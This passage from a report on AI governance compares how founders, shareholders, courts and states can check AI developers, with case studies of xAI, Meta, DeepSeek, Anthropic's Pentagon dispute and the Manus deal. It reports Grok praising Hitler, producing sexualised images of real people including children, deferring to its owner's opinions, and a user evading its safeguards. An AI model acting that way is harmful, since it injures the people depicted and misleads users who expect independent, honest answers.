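| December 2025 to January 2026: sexualised images of real people | X had added a tool for editing photographs | Restricted the tool in two steps after about two and three weeks | Regulators and governments |

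After the first failure, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had evaded its normal review. It published Grok's instructions and promised to monitor the system around the clock, but did not name the person responsible. Musk himself had made claims about South Africa similar to Grok's. That does not show he ordered the change. An independent inquiry could have established who did, but no forum required one.

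The July failure came from instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Grok copied extremist users, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and rewrote the code. Customers did not punish xAI much. Within a week of the posts, the American military gave it a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to three other developers.

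That same week, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company then changed the instructions again. One man's views can therefore reach a large audience through a model even if he never orders this.

In November, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used to disinfect against typhus. In later posts it said this was wrong and cited the historical evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026). Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, so the post became part of an ongoing criminal investigation.

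#### The image scandal

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined posts from the week to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which a campaign group extrapolated from a sample.

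UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports that the company dismissed the criticism as media lies when Reuters asked about the images, and that Musk answered public figures' concerns with laughing emojis. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) recounts that Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothes.

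Musk had the same power to stop Grok in both cases, but xAI took 16 hours to stop it in July and X took about three weeks in the winter. One likely reason is that the July posts only embarrassed the company, while the image tool attracted users. French prosecutors suspect that the company deliberately stirred up the controversy to raise its value before a stock market listing, but they have not proved this. Musk had called their investigation politically motivated when it was still about X's algorithms.

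Staff were in a poor position to object. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. French prosecutors say that X replaced an established child-protection tool with its own that year, and that X's reports of suspected abuse relating to France then fell by 81.4% between June and October (Deccan Herald's *X probe*).

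The restrictions did not fully solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Reuters had found Grok would still produce sexualised images when prompted. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July, accusing them of getting around its safeguards to make illegal images. The lawsuit may deter others, but it also blames the user when regulators are asking about the product.

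#### Where the investigations stand

Nearly a year later, the three main European investigations have produced more information than consequences.

- *Britain.* In October 2026 Ofcom said it had used its formal powers to gather extensive evidence but had not yet reached even a provisional view. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site. It cannot investigate images that people make in the separate Grok app, because of a gap in the law, though xAI restricted the app after Ofcom raised the matter.
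- *European Union.* The investigation was still open on 3 December. X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, and according to Vergnolle none of them assessed Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, so it may need to extend the order. Its €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was for other breaches.
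- *France.* Prosecutors summoned Musk for a voluntary interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. Investigating judges have since taken over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), and prosecutors want them to place Musk and three of his companies under formal investigation. The judges could issue a warrant if he failed to appear again.

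The Los Angeles Times reports that Musk welcomed news that American justice officials had refused to help the French. A foreign court can identify the person who controls a company and still struggle to question him if his own government won't cooperate.

Legislators have acted faster than investigators. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes a European ban, in force since early December, on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Outrage over Grok prompted the ban, but it applies to every developer.

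### Zuckerberg's decisions about Meta's models

Zuckerberg has become less willing to publish model weights. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, and he wrote a letter arguing that open models were safer and better for the company. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April 2026, though it has not given up open releases. Developers who had built products on Llama had no say in the change. The change was at least cautious, because Meta can still publish weights it has withheld but cannot recall Llama's.

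He has also held a model back over safety concerns, as he pointed out during the September 2026 debate about a slowdown. He did not say whether anyone at Meta could have insisted on the delay if he had wanted to go ahead.

A dispute over chatbots suggests that Meta's staff could not overrule Mark Zuckerberg. In internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court, employees wrote that they had pushed for parental controls on Meta's AI characters and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. In January 2026, with a trial approaching, the company suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built the controls.

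### What Meta's other shareholders want

Meta's shareholders vote every year on whether each share should carry one vote. Zuckerberg's votes defeat the proposal, so the total reveals little about what other shareholders think. A blogger at corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, removed his 3.42 billion votes from the results of the 27 May 2026 meeting, assuming he opposed every shareholder proposal and supported every director.

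| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal votes for all shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results separately for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess the privacy effects of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official count as about 1.31 billion votes for equal voting rights and 3.65 billion against. The proposal's supporters had put support among outside shareholders at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The second proposal would have made the blogger's estimate unnecessary, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it too.

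Equal votes would not necessarily make Meta more careful with AI. Most of the other shareholders also rejected the two AI proposals. They seem to want the power to remove Zuckerberg, but about four-fifths of their votes were for keeping him on the board.

### Courts, and how a controller can change them

Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can still sue him. The longest such case against Musk concerned Tesla, where he held about 22% of the shares. In 2018 Tesla's board granted him share options worth up to $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, challenged the award in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2024 the court's chief judge, Kathaleen McCormick, cancelled the award. She found that Musk had controlled the deal although he lacked a majority, that directors close to him had barely negotiated, and that the company had not properly informed shareholders before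 they voted on it.

Tesla's shareholders approved the award again that June, but McCormick refused to restore it. In December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court overruled her. Musk had already done six years' work for the pay, so the justices held that cancelling it could not fairly return both sides to where they had started. They awarded Tornetta's side $1 in damages. The justices disagreed about the board's conduct and left that question unresolved. The case made a powerful controller explain himself under oath, but by the time a court ruled the deal unfair, it was too late to undo it.

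Musk changed which courts would hear the next case. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two weeks after McCormick's first ruling. Tesla followed in June 2024, with the support of most shareholders other than Musk and his brother. In May 2025 Texas let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3% within days. A stake that size costs tens of billions of dollars, so an investor like Tornetta could no longer bring such a case.

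SpaceX's rules go further. According to Particle News, they require investors to give up jury trials and class actions, and they send most disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court that opened in 2024. The law professor Ann Lipton told TechCrunch, in *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit".

In February 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the controller of the travel company Tripadvisor could move it to Nevada over other shareholders' objections. The following month, after reports that Meta might leave Delaware too, the state's legislature made its law friendlier to controllers. The new definition of a controller starts at a third of the votes, so Musk would not have counted as Tesla's controller in 2018. The law also protects most deals that benefit a controller if either independent directors or independent shareholders approve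 them, whereas Delaware's courts had come to require both approvals for full protection.

#### Meta's non-voting shares

Meta took the first of those routes in October 2026. A committee of independent directors unanimously recommended a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, and holding companies connected with Zuckerberg approved it in writing. Those holding companies had 56.1% of the votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), so Meta held no shareholder meeting. It did not need the approval of the other shareholders, who had just voted heavily for equal voting rights.

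Each shareholder would receive one new share for every share they already owned. Meta could then raise money and pay staff in shares without reducing anyone's voting power. Zuckerberg could sell up to half his stake over time and keep all his votes, about 61% of the total, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta's vote counts imply that he owns about 13% of the company. If he sold half his stake, he would bear half as much of the loss from any bad decision but have the same power to make it.

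Shareholders filed ten lawsuits, led by a Californian teachers' pension fund and a Danish one. They argue that Zuckerberg put undue pressure on the board. This may be their best argument under the new law, because the protection depends on the directors' independence. *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* (Rutz, 2026) reported on 4 November that the court would hear a request to block the plan before it took effect, although Meta wanted to go straight to a full trial. Two weeks later, Meta agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial in April 2027. The agreement also delays a planned $60 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

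The lawsuits did in four weeks what the other shareholders could not have done by voting. But Meta has not abandoned the plan, and the change to its charter could still take effect on 19 January, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*.

Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. In July 2025 he and other directors settled a case over users' privacy on the second day of the trial, again before his turn to testify. The plaintiffs got something each time, but Zuckerberg never answered questions in open court in either case. After the 2025 settlement, the company was reportedly considering a move to a state such as Nevada (LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*).

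#### Harm to people who own no shares

Shareholder lawsuits also cover only part of what a controller can do wrong. In 2024 an activist investor argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the wider economy, since most of its shareholders also own other companies. The Delaware court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company (Bainbridge, 2024, *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion*). People harmed by a company's products, such as a teenager harmed by a chatbot, would have to turn to other courts.

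Those courts can impose penalties that a controller cannot escape by reincorporating. In March 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety, according to Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026). Meta took in more than that per day in the third quarter, so one penalty of that size is unlikely to change Zuckerberg's mind. But more than 2,400 other lawsuits were pending in May, and together they could cost far more.

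### Do founders think further ahead?

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects long-term projects, and that a founder will take care because his own wealth and name are at stake. SpaceX's early history supports the first argument. Musk kept paying after its first three rockets failed, when ordinary shareholders might have given up, and the fourth reached orbit in 2008.

Zuckerberg's spending on AI also requires patience. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs rose by 68% and its operating profit fell by 37% (Meta, 2026). But he had earlier invested in virtual reality with the same freedom, and that division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025. Although investors didn't have enough votes to remove him, they could still influence him by selling their shares. When the share price collapsed in late 2022, he cut 11,000 jobs within weeks.

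The Grok failures are harder to reconcile with this defence. Musk did not have to satisfy outside shareholders every quarter, yet X released an image tool without adequate safeguards. Freedom from impatient investors evidently does not prevent haste when the controller wants to move quickly. xAI also began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

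A controller's financial stake gives him a reason to prevent only the harms that would lower his company's value. Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX and would lose a fortune if it failed, but most of the harm from Grok's image tool fell on the women and children it depicted. Zuckerberg's plan to sell shares while keeping his votes would weaken even this financial incentive by reducing his stake. Concern for reputation seems to work better, since xAI acted within a day in July 2025, but only when the controller finds the publicity embarrassing.

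#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek provides some of the best evidence that a founder who controls a company can be patient. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded its early research through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so he did not need venture capitalists who wanted quick profits. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 for anyone to use.

Outsiders have fewer ways to question Liang than they have to question Musk or Zuckerberg. He rarely speaks in public, and DeepSeek has no prospectus or annual shareholder vote. When Italy's privacy regulator asked how the company handled personal data, DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. The regulator blocked the service in January 2025, but Italians could still run copies of R1 on their own machines.

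### The completed sheets

The first sheet covers the decision to release or withdraw a model or feature.

| Question | SpaceXAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | 2: Musk | 2: Zuckerberg | 1: Liang, though little is public about his part in releases |
| Who must be told? | 0: no known duty to give a regulator advance notice | 0: the same | 1: Chinese regulators, before a public service opens |
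| Who can question? | 2: regulators, though Musk stayed away from Paris | 2: courts and regulators | 1: Chinese authorities, with little on the public record |
| Who can stop? | 1: courts and governments, each in its own territory | 1: the same | 1: the same, but downloaded copies would remain |
| Who can remove the controller? | 0: only Musk | 0: only Zuckerberg | 0: only Liang |
| What happened the last time someone tried? | 1: X and xAI restricted images under pressure, but not completely | 1: staff reportedly lost the argument over chatbots, and Meta acted later | Untested: no challenge to a release is publicly known |

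For the decision to keep unequal votes at Meta, the last answer would score 0, because Zuckerberg simply outvoted the other shareholders.

The second sheet covers four decisions that differ in how easily anyone could undo them.

| Question | Grok's July 2025 update | Grok's image tool | Meta's Class C shares | DeepSeek's R1 weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, apart from posts people had seen | The tool, but not copies of the images | Yes, until Meta issues the shares | No |
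| Who can order it? | Musk | Musk, or courts and governments in their own territory | Meta or a Delaware court | DeepSeek, for its own copy only |
| How fast? | About 16 hours | About three weeks | A pause within four weeks, with a trial after six months | Never complete |
| At what cost to the controller? | Embarrassment | A popular feature | A delay in selling shares worth nearly $24 billion | Probably little |
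| Has anyone done it? | Yes, after public criticism | Partly, under pressure from regulators | Meta has paused the plan but not cancelled it | No |

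## Judging state ownership and state control

No government fully owns any of the developers discussed so far, but governments already control some of their decisions. The American government took Claude Fable 5 off the market with a letter, and Chinese regulators vet chatbots before public release. A state makes the laws that would normally hold a controller to account. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the state can hold a developer accountable and who can hold the state accountable.

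### Degrees of state control

| Degree | What the state can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Set conditions for its business, or take it elsewhere | The American military's contract with Anthropic |
| Licensor | Refuse permission to sell, export or release | The licence requirement for Fable |
| Minority holder | Vote its shares and receive dividends | The American stake in Intel |
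| Golden share | Veto named decisions or appoint a director | The American share in U.S. Steel |
| Requisition | Take over a company's operations for a time | The seizure of American steel mills in 1952 |
| Full ownership | Appoint the managers and overrule them | The Manhattan Project |

A larger stake does not always bring more control. In August 2025 the American government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. It has no board seat and must vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so its stake strengthens the directors instead of checking them. In U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a single share with no claim on profits. The share, which it received when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters.

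Requisition gives the state much more power, but usually only in an emergency. President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize the mills.

States can also receive shares in exchange for their help. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for publicly funded computing power. He argues that nationalisation rarely begins with a seizure, and that it has already begun if the term is defined broadly to include subsidies, export controls and government contracts. That definition is too broad for an assessor, who needs to know which decisions the state can make or block.

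### Cutting costs and improving quality

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a state should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do it. Their main example was prisons. A contract can fix the number of guards, but it cannot fully describe how well they should treat prisoners. The private owner can therefore save money by hiring worse guards without breaking the contract.

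In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does damage *b*(*e*), and the improvements are worth *β*(*i*). The total benefit to society is

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private owner keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to renegotiate with the government, and the two split its value equally. The private owner's benefit is therefore

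*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A public manager needs the government's approval for any change, and the government can carry out some of the manager's ideas without that manager. If *λ* is the fraction that it cannot carry out alone, the manager's benefit is

½*λ*[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

The government will not pay for savings that do harm, so the manager takes the damage into account. But the manager receives too little of the gain to try hard at either task.

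Suppose the saving is 4√*e*, each dollar saved does 75 cents of damage, improvements are worth 4√*i*, and *λ* is one half. The results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Effort on savings | Saved | Damage | Effort on improvements | Value of improvements | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 4.25 |
| Private owner | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
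| Public manager | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.9 |

The public manager does better here, mostly by leaving things alone. If each dollar saved did only 25 cents of damage, the private owner would do better, by 5 to 2.7. The two do about equally well when the damage is 63 cents per dollar saved.

A government could require an AI developer to test a model for thirty days before release, but no contract can specify how hard the testers should look. A private developer might meet the requirement with tired staff and easy tests. A state laboratory would have less reason to skimp on testing, but also less reason to invent a better way of finding a model's hidden aims.

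Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. The first is that the government buys the improvements, but nobody pays a developer for most of the safety it gives to strangers. If the private owner in the example received nothing for improvements, the total benefit would fall from 1 to −2. The second is that the government wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues accepted that the case for private provision is stronger when politicians hand out public jobs as favours and weaker when officials take bribes from contractors.

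In "The Proper Scope of Government", Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for state provision was very strong for police and armed forces, and the case for private provision strong for weapons production. Frontier AI resembles weapons production in that new ideas matter enormously, and policing in that a hidden loss of quality could do great harm. The public manager in their model faces no deadline, but a state laboratory in a race with a foreign rival might cut safety work to save time, even if it had no interest in saving money.

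### Secrecy and oversight in a democracy

The American government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and kept it secret from almost all of Congress. In 1943 Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into waste in defence spending, asked about an enormous new plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him not to investigate it, and Truman agreed. In 1944 Stimson told seven congressional leaders about the bomb so that they could get funding approved, and most other members voted for it without knowing what the money was for. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

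The generals in charge answered to the president and a few senior officials, who could question and replace them. But the forum that was supposed to check the president had agreed not to ask questions.

After the war, the army supported a bill that would have left officers with a large role in atomic energy. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. In August 1946 Truman signed a different law, which transferred control from the army to five civilian commissioners in January 1947. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners, and they had to keep a new joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". A democracy therefore changed who controlled its most dangerous technology within about sixteen months of the war's end.

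The new arrangement worked much better for Congress than for the public, because the law kept most atomic information secret. In December 1949 the same plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment now known as the Green Run, which the public did not find out about until 1986.

An elected government may also fail to supervise a company it owns when there is no secret to protect. The British state owns the Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran its branches, many of them for theft or false accounting, using evidence from its faulty Horizon software. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Full ownership gave ministers the power to intervene, but for years they left the prosecutions to the company's managers, who insisted that the software was reliable. Branch operators had to sue to prove that it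 wasn't. They succeeded in 2019, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the American military and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

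An ordinary customer who disliked these terms would have bought another model. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would also remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in defence work.

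Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

- *California.* On 27 August a federal judge set aside the designation made under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She held that a company openly enforcing its contract was no such thing. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she also concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.
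- *Washington.* On 25 September the appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives are irrelevant.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The Washington judges found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions.

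The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* goes further and suggests that a supplier could count as a risk merely because it can send software updates. If so, the ruling would also cover the ability to change or withdraw a hosted model, one of the main ways to correct a bad release. A developer that sells to the military would then have a reason to give up some of that ability.

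Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before he formally justified it, and that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards that the department might dislike.

The California injunction and the Washington ban are both in force, so defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of covered work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Other federal agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed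 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The state had to defend itself before independent judges and lost once, but it probably had time to finish removing Claude before the second court ruled. The challenge also depended on a private company with its own lawyers and a reason to fight. If the state had owned Anthropic, the same officials could have ordered the managers to drop the two restrictions, and there might have been nobody to bring the case.

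#### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 and limited who could use the model because the government had asked, but not ordered, it to do so.

A request can work as well as an order when the company knows what might follow a refusal. By then, Anthropic had lost its defence business and, for 18 days, its newest models. But Anthropic could point to a signed letter and a named law, while a company that agrees to a request leaves a court very little to review, and legislators may not hear about it. If the model was dangerous, the delay protected people with almost no legal burden, but outsiders would struggle to find out if officials were mistaken or wanted to help a rival. An assessor should therefore ask a developer for a list of the government requests it has followed, with dates and reasons.

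### When the state owns what it regulates

The civilian commission that took over the atomic programme also had to promote nuclear power and, from 1954, regulate it. Critics doubted that one body could do both well, and Congress split the commission in two in 1974. A government with shares in an AI developer would face a similar conflict. Kalash warns that the government may become less willing to investigate the company, enforce liability rules or challenge it over competition.

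Suppose a government owns half of a developer, and a safety order would lower the company's value by $40 billion but spare the public $100 billion of harm. The state would lose $20 billion through its shares, but its citizens would be spared five times as much, so it should issue the order. A private controller with the same stake would also lose $20 billion but might bear almost none of the public harm, so in principle the state has the better incentive.

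The difficulty is that officials count different things. A fund manager who has to report the value of the shares counts only the $20 billion. If the fund pays dividends to households, voters may notice it too, because $20 billion is about $150 per American household. They would notice a smaller payment more easily than an accident that never happened.

In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that a government with a large stake would have a reason to ensure the companies never fail. That would weaken one of the few remaining pressures on an entrenched controller, the need to persuade investors to put in more money. Kalash would allow public stakes only if the state promises no rescue, no immunity from the law and no guaranteed contracts, and a separate fund holds the shares.

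### The American proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed at the end of May that the federal government take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading developers through a one-time tax payable in shares. According to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*, the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, which it could use to block decisions that hurt citizens. Money from the holdings would fund direct payments, health care, education and housing. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, generally may not own more than 10% of a listed company. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values the proposed holdings at $7 trillion. Sanders has since introduced the bill, but there is no public sign that either chamber has voted on it.

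Owning half of the shares would not by itself give the government control. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their majority of general votes unless the law overrode the company's charter. Board seats would matter more. If the government held half of them, its directors could block a reckless release, but the company's directors could block the withdrawal of a release, and neither side could dismiss the chief executive alone. A rule for breaking ties would probably affect safety more than the size of the stake would.

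OpenAI's much smaller idea is to donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in the profits of AI companies. Government officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman for over a year, according to a CNBC report cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Moon put the stake under discussion at 5%. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be worth $62.5 billion. If the government sold it all at that price, it would raise a one-time sum of roughly $480 per household.

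Trump confirmed on 5 June that officials were considering stakes in AI companies, and spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". Asked about Sanders's plan, he said the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics. They differ on control, because Sanders wants votes and board seats while Trump talked about sharing the money. In October, Cameron still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation, and Anthropic's listing in November created no special class of shares for the government.

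Wilkins and Tucker (2026) support public stakes, arguing in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits. Kalash sees an advantage for the companies too, since giving up a few percent may cost them less than harsh regulation or a break-up. This ought to worry regulators, because a controller with something to hide could gain from donating a stake if it made the government less willing to act.

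### For and against nationalisation

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their case before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett argue that states control nuclear technology because it can produce both electricity and bombs, and that advanced AI may be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. They also argue that a few private firms are gaining economic power that they can turn into political power, and that the public has a claim on the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data.

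Khanna replies that a government can fence off a reactor but not a body of knowledge that has already spread to universities, free software and laptops. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but it is weaker for frontier training, which needs enormous data centres that inspectors could find and count. Khanna accepts that the nuclear comparison fits the most capable models best. He sees little reason to nationalise chip makers, and even less to nationalise the thousands of small companies that build products on other people's models.

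His other objection is that state laboratories would be slower and less inventive, as Hart and colleagues' model predicts. A slower laboratory, like a merged Western project, would be safer only if foreign developers did not overtake it.

The price is another obstacle. At recent valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost more than $2 trillion, and the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Sanders's proposed tax, paid in shares, would avoid this cost, but the owners would probably challenge it in court.

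A state can meet the fairness argument without taking control, through taxes or non-voting shares. The safety argument requires some power over releases and training, though a licence may provide enough. Only the argument about private power points clearly towards full ownership, and it is also the most open to the objection that power would then pass to a head of state, who could be harder to remove than any founder if they had an obedient AI workforce.

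### Accountability in a one-party state

A Chinese developer has to answer to the state for almost anything the state cares about. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted what would have been the largest share sale ever, by his payments company Ant. He disappeared from public view for almost three months. No controller of an American developer has faced anything comparable.

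One way the Chinese state influences companies is by owning small stakes in them. ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the Doubao models, has a Beijing subsidiary in which a company backed by state bodies has owned a 1% stake since 2021. The state-backed company has appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Officials call these holdings special management shares, and foreign journalists usually call them golden shares.

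DeepSeek gave the state a similar position when it first raised outside money, in June 2026. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* reports that the company raised around 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. The internet company Tencent contributed 10 billion. Like the other commercial investors, it invested through a partnership that Liang controls, and it has no votes and cannot sell for five years. A national AI fund contributed only about 1 billion but received voting shares that it can sell at any time. These terms come from press reports that Reuters could not independently confirm, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

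On those figures, the fund owns roughly a quarter of 1% of DeepSeek, while Liang has about 84% of the control. The state has negligible voting power, but it also licenses DeepSeek's services and can stop its founder from travelling, so its stake is mainly useful for seeing what happens inside the company. State money also matters more as foreign investors leave. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors' share of Chinese venture capital deals, by value, fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023.

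#### The Manus case

Manus makes AI agents and is not a frontier AI developer, but its sale to Meta tested how far the Chinese state's control extends. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law.

Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January and barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country in March, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In April the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that China claimed authority because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the technology.

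China's order to reverse Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus was carried out, although a person familiar with the order had told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back (Caixin, 2026, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*). Manus warned that some users might lose their data in the separation (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It has since raised over $500 million from investors including Tencent (Exame, 8 October 2026, *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta*).

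A government reversed a completed change of control in about four months, whereas Delaware's courts took almost two years to restore Musk's pay. But the government was fast partly because it used pressure that a democracy should not copy. Founders who cannot leave the country have little choice but to cooperate.

#### Who questions the state

Officials in a one-party state answer to superiors who can question them and to party discipline inspectors who can end their careers. That meets Bovens's definition of accountability, but every forum belongs to the same hierarchy. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final, so a company cannot challenge them in court. A journalist or legislator who thought the Manus order was mistaken would find it risky to lead a campaign against it.

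This matters most when the leadership itself wants something dangerous. When a company's carelessness embarrasses the party, the state will probably correct it faster than an American agency could. But if the party's leaders order a reckless release or a surveillance system, the inspectors who punish disobedience will help carry it out.

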